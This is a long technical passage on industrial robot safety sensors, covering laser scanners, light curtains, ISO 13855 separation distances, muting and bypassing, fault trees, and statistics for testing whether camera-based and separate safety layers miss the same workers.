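A laser scanner emits short pulses of infrared light and times their echoes. An object 4 metres away returns the light after about 27 billionths of a second. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses over a flat fan of up to 275 degrees, and each rotation takes 30 to 50 milliseconds in the model covered by SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Pro I/O* (2023). An engineer uses the manufacturer's software to draw the protective field, the zone that must stay empty. If the scanner detects something inside the field on two successive rotations, it switches off its safety output.

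The response time is

$$t_R = (t_S + t_I)\,n + t_O,$$

where $t_S$ is the time for one rotation, $t_I$ a small offset that keeps neighbouring scanners from disturbing each other, $n$ the number of rotations and $t_O$ the time for processing and output. With a 30-millisecond rotation, no offset, two rotations and 10 milliseconds for the output, the scanner responds in 70 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 11 centimetres in that time, compared with 59 centimetres during the longest delay of Bricher and Müller's body recognition. Engineers can raise $n$ to 16 so that stray light from another laser is less likely to stop the robot, but the response then takes 490 milliseconds.

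The scanner's safety output is a pair of wires that carry about 24 volts while the field is clear. The robot stops if that voltage is lost, whether because the scanner detects something, a cable is cut or the power supply fails. About four times a second, the scanner switches each wire off for at most 300 microseconds to check that it can still do so. If it finds an internal error, it switches off at least one of the two wires, which is enough to stop the robot.

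A light curtain does the same job with two posts, one that sends a row of parallel infrared beams and one that receives them. According to SICK's *Operating instructions deTec4 safety light curtain*, the curtain's output switches off when an object completely blocks one or more beams.

A "clear" signal from a light curtain is stronger evidence than one from a scanner, because every beam has to reach the receiver. A dead sender or a dirty window therefore stops the robot just as a person would. A scanner normally treats any direction that returns no echo as empty, much as a camera system takes an empty list of people to mean that nobody is there. Manufacturers have partly closed this gap by letting the scanner check that a wall or door frame is still where it should be, and switch off if it has detected nothing at all for a long time. Switching off in this case is the opposite of the three-second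 rule in Pippera Badguna and colleagues' camera system.

IEC 61496, the standard for these devices, sorts them into types by how reliably they must find their own faults. The sensor maker Leuze explains the differences in its guide *Electro-sensitive protective devices*. If a single fault stops a type 4 device from detecting objects, the device must lock itself in the "off" state within its normal reaction time. A type 3 device may take up to five seconds to find a fault that weakens detection. After a fault, a type 2 device may provide no protection until its next periodic test.

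SICK's scanner is a type 3 device that reaches performance level d, with an average of 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 1,400 years of continuous running. That figure counts only failures of the device, not cases where someone reaches over a working scanner's field.

### Tested detection capability

Manufacturers test these sensors with simple objects, such as a rod of known diameter, because detection doesn't depend on the object being human. The table gives the smallest object that each of two SICK devices reliably detects. The scanner figures are for its longest-range version with a 50-millisecond rotation.

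| Device and setting | Smallest object | Maximum range or width |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 30 mm | 4.5 m |
| Laser scanner | 50 mm | 7 m |
| Laser scanner | 70 mm | 9 m |
| Light curtain for fingers | 14 mm | 16 m |
| Light curtain for hands | 30 mm | 24 m |

The scanner's range depends on the object's size because the gaps between its pulses widen with distance. In this version the pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, or 16 millimetres at 9 metres, so at least four of them hit a leg 70 millimetres wide.

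Detection also depends on reflectance. The scanner detects surfaces that return as little as 1.8% of the light, which SICK's *Product information microScan3 THE NEW GENERATION OF SAFETY LASER SCANNERS* compares to a pair of black trousers. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists the same limit for a competing device and gives a maximum object speed of 1.6 m/s, the standard walking speed, so the specification does not cover someone running.

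Such a specification can cover people nobody tested. If a scanner detects a black cylinder 70 millimetres wide, it should also detect a wider or brighter leg in the same place, whatever the rest of the body is doing. Engineers cannot reason this way about a neural network, which may detect one set of standing figures much more reliably than another, as happened with Agarwal and colleagues' renders.

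Reflective workwear is a smaller problem for SICK's scanner than it was for the cars in the night tests. The scanner detects surfaces far brighter than white paper, although it measures their distance less accurately.

### How far away a light curtain must be

A curtain has to be far enough from the robot that the robot stops before a person who breaks a beam can reach it. The long-standing formula in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, is

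$$S = K\,T + C, \qquad C = 8\,(d - 14),$$

where $S$ is the distance in millimetres, $K$ the speed of approach, $T$ the total time until the robot has stopped and $d$ the smallest object the curtain detects. $C$ allows for how far fingers or a hand can pass between the beams before blocking one. This version of $C$ applies to curtains with a resolution of 40 millimetres or finer.

With a resolution of 30 millimetres, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a speed of 1,600 mm/s,

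$$S = 1600 \times 0.4 + 8\,(30 - 14) = 640 + 128 = 768 \text{ mm}.$$

The engineer must first calculate the distance using 2,000 mm/s, the speed of a reaching hand, which gives 928 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the standard allows a second calculation at walking speed, provided the result is at least 500. The 0.4 seconds should include a margin for worn brakes. Leuze cites a requirement to add at least 10% to the measured stopping time, and an extra 0.04 seconds adds 64 millimetres at walking speed.

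ISO (2024) published the current edition of the standard in November 2024. In the new formula, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives it,

$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

$D_{DS}$ accounts for reaching past the safeguard, and $Z$ covers effects such as measurement error, reflections and fading brakes. The speeds and the 500-millimetre rule are unchanged. The allowance for reaching through a curtain also seems unchanged at fine resolutions. For sensors that detect objects between 40 and 55 millimetres, the new edition sets it at $12(d-40) + 208$, and the old formula also gives 208 at 40 millimetres. The example therefore still comes to 768 millimetres if $Z$ is zero and reaching over or under the curtain does not require a greater distance.

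The light curtain often has to be farther from the danger. If the danger is 1.4 metres above the floor and the top beam is at 1 metre, someone can lean over the curtain, so the older tables require an allowance of 1,200 millimetres instead of 128. This raises the distance to 1.84 metres. The new edition also requires engineers to calculate how far someone can reach under a curtain, according to an interview in Controls, Drives & Automation.

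Distances for other sensors depend mainly on whether they can detect an arm. *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies the new edition to certified 3D cameras and 3D scanners. The table uses the guidance's allowances with the stopping time from the curtain example. The scanner row uses the 2010 rule for a horizontal field 200 millimetres above the floor and adds SICK's measurement tolerance of 65 millimetres.

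| Safeguard | Distance with a stopping time of 0.4 s |
|---|---|
| Light curtain, 30 mm resolution, too tall to reach over | 768 mm |
| 3D sensor that detects a 55 mm object | 1,133 mm |
| 3D sensor that detects a 70 mm object | 1,610 mm |
| 3D sensor that detects a 200 mm object | 1,740 mm |
| Horizontal laser scanner at ankle height | 1,825 mm |

The jump between 55 and 70 millimetres occurs because a sensor with 70-millimetre resolution cannot reliably detect an arm. The standard therefore assumes that the sensor misses the whole arm and adds 850 millimetres to the distance to allow for it. This extra distance makes missed arms, like those in Bricher and Müller's tests, harmless.

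### Over, under and behind the field

A laser scanner covers one flat slice of the room, often close to the floor. In the NIST setup that Falco described to Tech Briefs, scanners monitored the operators' ankles. A person's arm can reach over such a field undetected, so only the extra distance between the field and the robot protects it. That distance is calculated for a person standing on the floor. If a worker steps onto a half-loaded pallet, the scanner no longer detects them because both feet are above its plane.

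People can also crawl under a detection field. DGUV reports a test in which 41 of 43 schoolchildren, all at least 14 years old, crawled under an invisible field 300 millimetres above the floor. Thirty of them also managed it at 250 millimetres, but only one person did at 200. ISO 13855 covers people from the age of 14, so the children were close to the smallest people it covers. The standard's 2024 edition reduced the maximum height from 300 to 200 millimetres for fields that only detect someone's entry, unless a risk assessment supports 300.

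A field at a height of 300 millimetres can also pass over someone who has collapsed and is lying flat. Even at 200 millimetres, the field's height is not exact, because the plane of SICK's scanner can deviate by up to 100 millimetres at 5.5 metres. Detection therefore still depends on a person's pose, but an engineer can use a tape measure to find which poses the scanner could miss.

An object in the scan plane hides whatever is behind it, as it would from a camera. If the scanner in the pallet cell is on the robot's base, the pallet hides the worker crouching behind it. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) calls for additional protection where engineers can't avoid such obstacles. A second scanner on the far side of the pallet would detect the worker's feet.

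A vertical curtain detects a worker only while he is crossing it. Once he is past the beams, the curtain has no record that he is inside. Engineers usually add a restart interlock, which keeps the robot stopped until someone presses a reset button outside the cell. This protects the worker only if the person at the button knows he is there, and the colleague in Goseong did not.

A second, horizontal curtain can monitor the floor behind the first. In SICK's design, a break in the first curtain activates the second, and the outputs can switch back on after both have been clear for half a second. A worker who climbs onto the machine leaves both fields clear, so the outputs could switch back on while the worker is still there. Leuze therefore considers a restart interlock essential wherever someone can leave a horizontal field by climbing.

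Engineers also make mistakes when they draw the detection zones. DGUV's research institute studied scanners on mobile machines because their zones sometimes had the wrong dimensions in practice. A scanner's electrical self-tests do not detect that a zone is, for example, 30 centimetres too short.

### Sunlight, dust and mirrors

Laser scanners and light curtains work in the dark because they supply their own light, but strong light can interfere with them. SICK specifies its scanner for up to 40,000 lux of ambient light but only 3,000 lux from a source directly in the scanning plane, and low sun through a loading door can exceed the lower limit. Too much light usually causes an unnecessary stop.

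Dust also tends to stop the robot. The scanner tolerates an even layer of dirt that blocks up to 30% of the light, but it switches off its outputs when heavily contaminated. Fog or airborne dust shortens a light curtain's range, according to ABB's *Orion1 Extended Quick Guide* (2015), and the curtain's output switches off when too little light arrives.

Mirrors are more dangerous because they can hide a person without triggering a stop. A shiny surface beside a light curtain can reflect light around someone's hand to the receiver, so the blocked beam still appears intact. The standard reduces this risk by limiting the angle over which the posts send and receive light to 2.5 degrees either side for type 4 devices and 5 degrees for type 2. Engineers also have to keep reflective surfaces a minimum distance away.

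A strong reflector behind a scanner's field can distort the measured distance to a person in front of it. SICK adds 350 millimetres to the field in that case. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* requires an extra 200 millimetres if a highly reflective background is within 1.5 metres of the field.

### Radar, pressure mats and certified 3D cameras

Safety-rated radar sends out radio waves and detects movement from changes in the echo. Darkness, dust and glare have little effect on it. Radio waves also pass through cardboard and many plastics, so a radar may detect a worker behind a stack of light boxes, but metal goods or bottled water would block most of the signal. A motionless person is harder to detect, though some products are sensitive enough to respond to breathing, so they are useful for preventing a restart while someone is still inside. The robot's own movement also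 changes the echo, so engineers often aim the radar at the approaches to the arm, or rely on it only while the arm is stationary. There is little research on radar for separation monitoring. Only two of the 34 studies listed in *Perception and Computation for Speed and Separation Monitoring Architectures* used it.

A pressure mat reacts to weight, so it would detect the worker behind the pallet even if the boxes hid him completely. It misses an arm that reaches past its edge and a person who has stepped from the mat onto the machine. Pallets and forklifts also trigger it, so a mat suits a strip of floor where only people should be.

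Certified 3D cameras are the hardest of these sensors to assess because they can resemble the camera they are meant to back up. DGUV describes a sensor above the robot that monitors a cylinder of space around the robot. The cylinder has to end above the floor, or the sensor would detect the floor as an intrusion. The monitored zone also includes the cone of space between the cylinder and the sensor, because a large object there would hide whatever is below it. The robot stops when something enters the cone, so this form of occlusion does not lead to a missed detection.

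Such a camera avoids some shared causes of failure but not others. A certified camera that measures occupied space has no network trained to recognise people, so it doesn't share the human detector's difficulty detecting crouching workers. It also has its own processor and self-tests. But if engineers mount it beside the ordinary camera, the same pallet or cloud of steam can obscure both views. A certified stereo camera also shares more lighting problems with an ordinary camera than a time-of-flight camera does.

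Certification requires a manufacturer to show how a device behaves within stated limits, including how it responds to faults it detects, but it does not give the device a second viewpoint. A certified camera on the opposite wall provides more independence than one on the same bracket, and a certified device provides less if its software relies on a neural network to find people.

### The sensors and the three causes of shared misses

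The table shows how far each sensor protects people whom the robot's ordinary camera layers are likely to miss.

| Sensor | Person hidden from the camera | Poor light or glare | Unusual pose or appearance | Main gap of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Reduces, from a different viewpoint | Removes darkness, reduces glare | Removes for any body part in the plane | Anything above or below the plane |
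| Light curtain | Removes at the entrance | Removes darkness, reduces glare | Removes at the entrance | People already inside |
| Safety radar | Reduces, depending on the material | Removes | Mostly removes | People who keep very still, metal obstacles |
| Pressure mat | Removes on the mat | Removes | Mostly removes on the mat | Arms past the edge, feet off the mat |
| Certified 3D camera on the same bracket | Leaves, unless the robot stops for hidden space | Reduces | Removes if it classifies nothing | Small body parts, low bodies |

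A separate sensor can greatly reduce the joint miss rate. In the earlier example with hard encounters, a judge and SSM both missed 0.25% of people. Suppose engineers add a scanner that misses 1% of people for reasons unrelated to what makes an encounter hard for the cameras. All three layers then miss 0.0025% of people, or one in 40,000.

That result assumes the sensors' failures are unrelated. If the hard encounters involve workers behind a pallet that also hides half of them from the scanner, the rate returns to about 0.125%, the same as with another camera layer. The position of a separate sensor can therefore matter as much as its type. The scanner, judge and human detector may also share the stop controller and brakes, and extra sensors do not protect against failures in those parts.

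None of these sensors replaces the judge. A scanner cannot detect whether the robot is holding a box or a knife. Leuze also warns that such devices are usually unsuitable for thermal hazards and do not stop objects that a machine throws.

### Muting and bypassing

A sensor that reacts to everything also reacts to the pallets that have to enter and leave. Light curtains therefore have a muting function, which suspends protection while material passes through. In SICK's design, two independent signals must indicate that the object is material and not a person. These signals can come from simple sensors placed so that a pallet triggers both in the right order.

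Muting, which temporarily suspends a light curtain so that material can pass, brings classification back into a system that otherwise avoids it. If an engineer takes both muting signals from a camera network that labels objects as "pallet" or "person", mistaking a person for a pallet switches the curtain off as that person enters. The curtain then fails together with the camera, even though it is a separate certified device. A laser scanner has the same weakness if a vision-language judge can shrink its protective field after classifying an approaching object as a cart. A safe design lets the learned layers trigger additional stops but not cancel any.

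Another function, blanking, ignores selected beams so that a conveyor or table can stay in a light curtain's field. The device checks that the object is still there, because removing it would leave a gap in the protection. Leuze notes that engineers must also close off the object's shadow, for instance with a mechanical barrier.

Workers may make their own exceptions to a protected zone if the robot stops too often. DGUV reports an experiment in which 20 people assembled parts beside a virtual robot surrounded by an invisible protected zone. They entered a spherical zone much less often than a box-shaped one, which was larger and had corners that extended into their path. Adding a warning zone around the protected zone also reduced entries. Some people kept extra distance, while others took shortcuts and accepted a stop if it reduced output only slightly.

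The experiment measured how often people triggered the sensor, not how often they disabled it. DGUV nevertheless advises fitting the zone closely to the danger, so that workers have less reason to bypass the sensor. Having the scanner check the position of a wall or door frame also helps, because it then switches off if someone turns it the wrong way. This check would not reveal that someone had reduced the field in the software.

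Even occasional bypassing removes much of the benefit. If workers disable the scanner in the example for a tenth of the time, the joint miss rate rises from 0.0025% to about 0.027%, almost eleven times as high. The real increase could be greater, because workers are most likely to disable a sensor while doing maintenance or clearing jams, when they are also closest to the robot and in the poses that cameras miss most.

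### Robots without a fixed perimeter

A mobile robot has no entrance for a light curtain to guard, so it has to carry its protective field with it. Automated factory vehicles have done this for years, using scanners that monitor the floor in the direction of travel and switch to a longer field as the vehicle speeds up. SICK warns that someone may already be inside the new field when it becomes active, so the scanner has to switch early enough for the vehicle to stop.

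The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a calculation for this case, which BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) lists among the main changes. Pilz gives an extra term for the distance the machine itself travels:

$$S_M = v_0 T - \tfrac{1}{2} b\,t_b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} a\,t_r^2.$$

Here $v_0$ is the machine's speed, $b$ its braking rate, $t_b$ the braking time, $a$ any acceleration before braking begins and $t_r$ the response time of the safety system. A robot that moves at a steady 1 m/s, responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.6 seconds to stop and travels 0.35 metres. A person walking towards it covers 0.96 metres in that time, so the field has to extend 1.31 metres before any allowance for reach or measurement error. If the robot moves at 2 m/s, the field has to extend 2.96 metres before the same allowances.

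Such distances suit a wide factory aisle but not a kitchen. A household robot has to approach tables, chairs and the people it serves, so the space around it is never empty. A scanner cannot distinguish a chair leg from a human leg, and a robot that stopped for both could do very little. Engineers can shrink the scanner's field when the robot reaches a work area, but the robot then needs another way to check that no person is in the removed part, and using the camera for this brings back the shared failure.

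Humanoids add further problems. Their arms and upper bodies extend well beyond their feet, so an ankle-high field does not show how close a hand is to someone's face. Their bodies also tilt as they walk. If a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor tips forward by five degrees, it detects the floor 2.3 metres ahead as an obstacle. If it tips backward equally far, its scanning plane is 55 centimetres high at 4 metres, well above a person lying on the floor. Cutting the power can also make a humanoid fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

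Sensors on the robot's surface avoid some of these problems because they move with each limb. Rozlivek and colleagues simulated a proximity-sensing cover with a reach of 10 to 30 centimetres. A person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses 30 centimetres in 0.19 seconds, so such a cover can prevent contact only if the limb is slow enough to stop within that time. On a household robot, limits on speed and force therefore have to provide much of the protection that an empty zone provides in a factory.

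### Cost, floor space and lost output

The usual objection to separate sensors is their cost when the robot already has cameras. A safety scanner costs many times as much as an ordinary depth camera, a cell may need two scanners, and a qualified engineer has to plan and check the installation. That expense could decide whether a cheap household robot is viable. In a factory, the price comparison is misleading because an ordinary depth camera is not safety-rated. A developer who used one for the protective stop would also have to pay for evidence that it works, and that evidence is much harder to produce for a neural network than for a device that a technician can test with a black rod.

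Floor space is a stronger objection. Around a danger zone 3 metres square, the distances in the earlier table give a protected area of 21 square metres with light curtains and 44 with a horizontal scanner. People can still walk through the scanner's field, but doing so stops the robot. Faster brakes or a slower robot shrink both areas. A 3D sensor that can detect an arm needs much less space than a scanner at ankle height, if it responds as fast.

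Lost output is a stronger objection to laser scanners. The robot in Bricher and Müller's trial worked faster with the best camera method than with the scanner, although part of that gain depended on the camera recognising body parts correctly. Companies can recover some output without the risk of misrecognition if they use camera records only to resize the scanner's field, as Bajrami and colleagues did. Where people and robots must share the same space all day, a protective field may never be clear for long enough to be useful. Engineers then have to make contact harmless by using a slow, light arm and a tool that cannot cut or burn.

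## Finding and testing for shared failures

A scanner on the far side of the pallet protects the crouching worker only if its stop does not depend on something that has already failed in the camera layers. A designer can check this by tracing each layer back from its stop command to the physical signal it starts with, and listing everything the layer depends on. Any item on more than one list is a candidate common cause.

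### Tracing each layer back to its signal

In the pallet cell, SSM requests a stop when a distance is too short. Measuring that distance requires depth data, a calibration and a detected person. Detecting the person requires a neural network, a computer and an image, and the image requires a camera, a lens, power, a clock and light reflected from the worker. Tracing what the judge needs to answer "refuse" soon leads to the same camera.

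The table compares the two lists, assuming that both programs run on one workstation and that the judge receives only the image and the instruction.

| Item | Judge | SSM | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Above the arm | Same | Both lose whatever the boxes hide |
| Camera and lens | One RGB-D camera | Same | Dirt hides the same area from both |
| Light source | Ceiling lamps | Same for detection | Both get a poor image |
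| Power | Camera's supply | Same | Images stop, which software can notice |
| Clock | Camera timestamps | Same | Both may analyse an old image |
| Calibration | Not used | Lens data, camera position | Only SSM gets a wrong distance |
| Computer | Workstation | Same | Both respond late or not at all |
| Model | Vision-language model | Human detector | Depends on whether they share an image encoder |
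| Training data | Often undisclosed | Public photographs | Both may miss rare poses |
| Stop command | Safety controller | Same | Neither can stop the robot |

A designer should address a shared viewpoint before a shared power supply, because a power failure is easier to detect than a worker hidden from view. The viewpoint is also the easiest item to overlook, because it does not appear on any parts list or wiring diagram.

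Model names can also hide a shared item. Bajrami and colleagues used a pose estimator with its publicly released weights, without retraining it. This was harmless in their cells because the camera unit was outside the safety-rated signal path. But if two safety layers used the same downloaded weights under different product names, they would have identical blind spots.

Tracing can prove that two layers depend on each other, but not that they are independent. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes, which no list of parts would have revealed.

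### A fault tree for the crouching worker

A fault tree shows which combinations of the listed items lead to an accident. It starts from the event the designer wants to prevent and works back through its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. For the pallet cell, leaving out force limiting and the stop button, the tree reads:

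- The arm keeps moving at full speed near the worker if
  - the stop circuit or brakes fail, **or**
  - neither camera layer requests a stop, which requires both of the following:
    - SSM requests no stop, because the boxes hide too much of the worker, the image is frozen, or the detector misses a worker who is visible enough to recognise, **and**
    - the judge requests no stop, because the boxes hide too much of the worker, the image is frozen, or the judge misses a worker who is visible enough to recognise.

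Two of the causes appear in both branches. Let $V$ stand for the blocked view, $F$ for the frozen image, $D$ and $J$ for the separate mistakes of the detector and the judge, and $X$ for a failure of the stop circuit or brakes. If a plus sign means "or" and a product means "and", the tree simplifies to

$$X + (V + F + D)(V + F + J) = X + V + F + DJ.$$

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is just enough to cause the accident. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that a cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. $V$ is such a set, so one blocked view defeats both layers.

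An engineer who multiplies the two branches without simplifying them first will underestimate the risk. Suppose the boxes hide the worker in 0.5% of encounters, each program misses 1% of the remaining workers, and nothing else fails. Each branch then fails in about 1.5% of encounters, and multiplying these rates gives 0.022%. The correct figure is 0.51%, about 23 times higher. This calculation still treats $D$ and $J$ as independent, although a crouching pose makes both more likely. The correlation formula from the section on lost protection can correct for this.

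Now suppose the designer adds a scanner on the far side of the pallet and wires it directly to the safety controller. If $S$ means that the scanner misses the worker or has failed, the tree becomes

$$X + (V + F + DJ)\,S.$$

A blocked camera view alone can no longer cause the accident. The stop circuit and brakes are still single points of failure, so designers duplicate and test them.

This result depends on the direct wiring. If the scanner's signal passed through the workstation, and a crashed workstation could leave the signal at "clear", the crash would appear in all three branches and again be a single point of failure. The scanner would also add nothing if the same stack hid the worker from it, because $V$ would then imply $S$.

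A fault tree contains only the events that somebody thought of. Before the night tests of car braking, few engineers would have drawn a branch for reflective strips that prevent a car from responding to a pedestrian. Engineers have to run tests to find such causes.

### Recording who missed whom

In a joint test, people act out staged encounters in front of all the layers at once, and the testers record which layers missed each person. Separate tests give only each layer's own miss rate.

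Testers should switch off the robot or replace it with a recording of its movements, because otherwise the first layer to detect the person stops the robot and changes the rest of the encounter. They also have to define a miss in advance. For the pallet cell, a sensible definition is that a layer misses a person if it has not requested a stop by the time the person reaches the protective separation distance, or if it withdraws the request while the person is still within that distance.

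*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines dangerous errors in self-driving cars as patterns over a stretch of driving, such as failing to detect objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the car's images.

The record of who was there has to come from something other than the layers under test, such as a script, floor sensors or a person watching from another angle. Bermuth and colleagues labelled their parcel-handling images by hand-correcting joint positions suggested by one of their detectors, and regularly switched detectors to avoid favouring one. This saves a lot of work, but when all the detectors miss someone, which is the case a joint test is meant to count, that person is labelled only if the annotator notices them.

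Testers should report the results separately for each condition. The table gives invented results for 1,000 encounters.

| Condition | Encounters | Judge missed | SSM missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, clear view | 400 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Crouching, clear view | 200 | 20 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Partly hidden by boxes | 200 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 24 |
| Dim light | 200 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 1.6 |

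Both layers missed 68 of the 1,000 people, but that 6.8% mostly reflects how many hard cases the testers chose to stage. To estimate the rate in the working cell, they need to know how often each condition occurs there:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{both miss} \mid c),$$

where $c$ runs over the conditions. Salay and colleagues split the error rates of driving systems in the same way. If 97% of real visitors are upright and in clear view and each of the other conditions accounts for 1%, the joint miss rate is about 0.34%. If boxes partly hide 5% of visitors instead of 1%, at the expense of the upright group, it rises to 1.34%, and the testers can calculate this without repeating the test.

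The upright group adds nothing to either estimate because its 400 encounters included no joint misses. But with only 400 encounters, the group's joint miss rate could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Because almost all visitors are in this group, that rate could add 0.73 percentage points to the overall rate, more than twice the original estimate. The test therefore needs the most encounters in this group, even though its cases are easy.

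### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters

Suppose a designer wants to show that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no joint miss in $N$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^N$. The designer needs enough encounters for a clean result to be unlikely if the rate were as high as the limit. As Gottschalk and colleagues show for self-driving cars, this requires

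$$N \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing an unsafe system. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln \alpha$ is about 3, so the test needs about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. At one encounter every two minutes, that takes 1,000 hours. One joint miss along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000.

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates saves almost no testing, because the designer must first show that the layers are independent, or at least that the correlation between their misses is below about 0.01. Showing that each layer misses fewer than 1 person in 100 takes only about 370 encounters per layer, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula for independent layers. But by their approximation, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about 27,000 encounters, even if the true correlation is zero.

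The encounters also have to be independent. Thirty thousand images from one afternoon contain far fewer than 30,000 independent encounters. Repeating a test with the same few people is only slightly better. If ten people each walk in 3,000 times, and the outcomes for the same person have a correlation of just 0.01, the test is equivalent to about 970 independent encounters after the standard correction for grouped data. If the developers retrain either network, they have to start the count again.

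### Hard cases, simulation and fault injection

Showing that two layers fail together takes far fewer encounters than showing that they don't. In the invented test, 200 encounters with partly hidden workers were enough to show it. If such encounters make up 1% of visits, they alone bring the joint miss rate to about 0.25%, or 25 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Staging hard cases is the most efficient way to reject a bad design, but it isn't enough to approve a design because nobody can stage a condition that nobody has thought of.

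Simulation can render 30,000 encounters overnight, including a person lying under a moving arm, and record exactly where everyone is. But rendered people are an imperfect substitute for real ones. In Agarwal and colleagues' scenes, the choice of human model affected recall as much as the pose did. Two networks might also both fail on rendered skin or fabric, which would make their misses look more correlated than they are on real people. If 30,000 simulated encounters produce no joint miss, that result applies to the simulator, and the designer needs real encounters to show that it also holds in the cell.

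Simulation is more dependable for geometry. It can show whether a stack of boxes blocks a line of sight even if the worker's trousers look unrealistic.

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault while a person or mannequin is in the cell, where the robot cannot reach them. They might freeze or delay the image, shift the calibration or cover part of the lens. A few runs can show whether the fault disables both layers and whether the robot stops. Fault injection also helps check the dependency lists. If overloading the judge's graphics processor slows SSM, the two share a resource that is missing from a list. Fault injection does not reveal functional insufficiencies such as a detector's trouble with crouching workers.

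### What a comparison between sensors can reveal

Once the robot is in use, software can keep comparing what the robot's safety layers detect. The table shows the possible outcomes of comparing how many people two detectors find, assuming there is at most one worker and there are no false alarms.

| Worker in the cell | Detector A finds | Detector B finds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | Agree |
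| Yes | 1 | 1 | Agree |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | Disagree |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | Agree |

If the detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, and the robot can stop without knowing which. But the first and last rows differ only in whether a worker is present, so software that receives only the two outputs cannot distinguish an empty robot cell from a shared miss.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a general method for such comparisons, called a diagnostic graph. One side of the graph lists the ways each part of the perception system can fail, such as "the camera detector missed an obstacle". The other side lists tests, each linked to the failures that could make it fail. After the tests are run, an algorithm looks for the set of failures that best explains the results. For example, if the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, and those two agree,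 the simplest explanation is a camera failure.

They tried this in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and sensor-fusion software in pairs. The test for a missed obstacle compared how many obstacles each sensor reported in the area both could see. The best algorithm ran in about a millisecond and correctly judged 93% of the possible failures to be present or absent. But most were absent most of the time, and it identified only 67% of those that were present. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was a better way to decide whether anything was wrong, and was right 89% of the time.

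One of their scenarios shows the effect of a shared miss. A deer crosses the road, and at first the radar detects it but the camera software does not. Their counts differ, so the monitor raises an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car would need only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer leaves the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar software both miss it, so their counts agree, and for a few metres the monitor reports no failure. The alarm returns when the radar detects the deer again. The early alarm would still have prevented the accident, but only because a third sensor, the radar, had detected the deer before the shared miss.

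Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test should account for how unlikely it is that an obstacle has disappeared. In the pallet cell, this would help only if the detector had found the worker before he crouched.

They also calculated how many simultaneous failures the method is guaranteed to identify correctly. For Apollo, the number was five if every test fails whenever something in its scope is wrong, and three if a test might pass when everything in its scope is wrong, as in a shared miss. If a test might pass whenever anything is wrong, there was no guarantee. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about shared failures that the comparisons cannot check.

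Stopping at every disagreement can make a robot or car hard to use. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce the number of stops by constructing a plausible alternative scene when a monitor detects a failure. If the radar found an obstacle that the camera missed, the alternative scene includes it, and the car reacts only if its planned path would be much riskier in that scene. According to the paper, this works only if at least one part of the perception system has produced the correct result.

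Disagreements in the operating logs can also make a pair of layers look safer than it is. Ecologists estimate how many animals two surveys both missed by multiplying the number found only by the first survey by the number found only by the second, then dividing by the number found by both. In the invented test with partly hidden workers, the judge alone found 30 people, SSM alone found 10, and both found 110. The estimate is 30 × 10 / 110, or about 3 people missed by both, but the true number was 50. The calculation assumes that the surveys are independent, so its estimate is too low when both layers tend to miss the same people.

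### The case for relying more on learned detection

Some researchers argue that well-tested learned detection could take over more of the protection. Unlike a scanner, a learned detector can distinguish body parts, so the robot can touch a person's hand but stay away from the head. A factory is also more controlled than a road. Its owner can choose the lighting, the workers' clothing and the camera positions, so the detector encounters fewer unfamiliar conditions.

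The Augsburg study by Bermuth and colleagues is a careful attempt at this. A robot lifts returned parcels from a pallet to a table, where a worker opens them. The system's three pose estimators use the same five stereo cameras. Two estimators use only colour images, and the third also uses depth. The software sets safety margins of different sizes around the worker's head, torso and hands, and stops the robot if it enters any of them. The robot also stops if position data stop arriving.

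No single estimator placed every joint within half a metre of its true position, but the estimators' combined output did, so different designs can make up for each other's mistakes even when they use the same images. The shared cameras still affected the results because they did not take their pictures at the same instant, which made the estimated positions of fast-moving people less accurate. The largest errors were at the ankles, which were often hidden.

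Bermuth and colleagues also acknowledge that the system is far from certification. They place it in category B, the most basic structure in ISO 13849-1, because the three estimators feed one channel and a single program monitors the distance. Its self-tests cover less than 60% of dangerous failures. They estimate that even a low reliability rating would require showing an average of at least three years between dangerous failures. By the same statistics as before, showing this with 95% confidence would take about nine years of running without a dangerous failure, though that time could be split across several cells.

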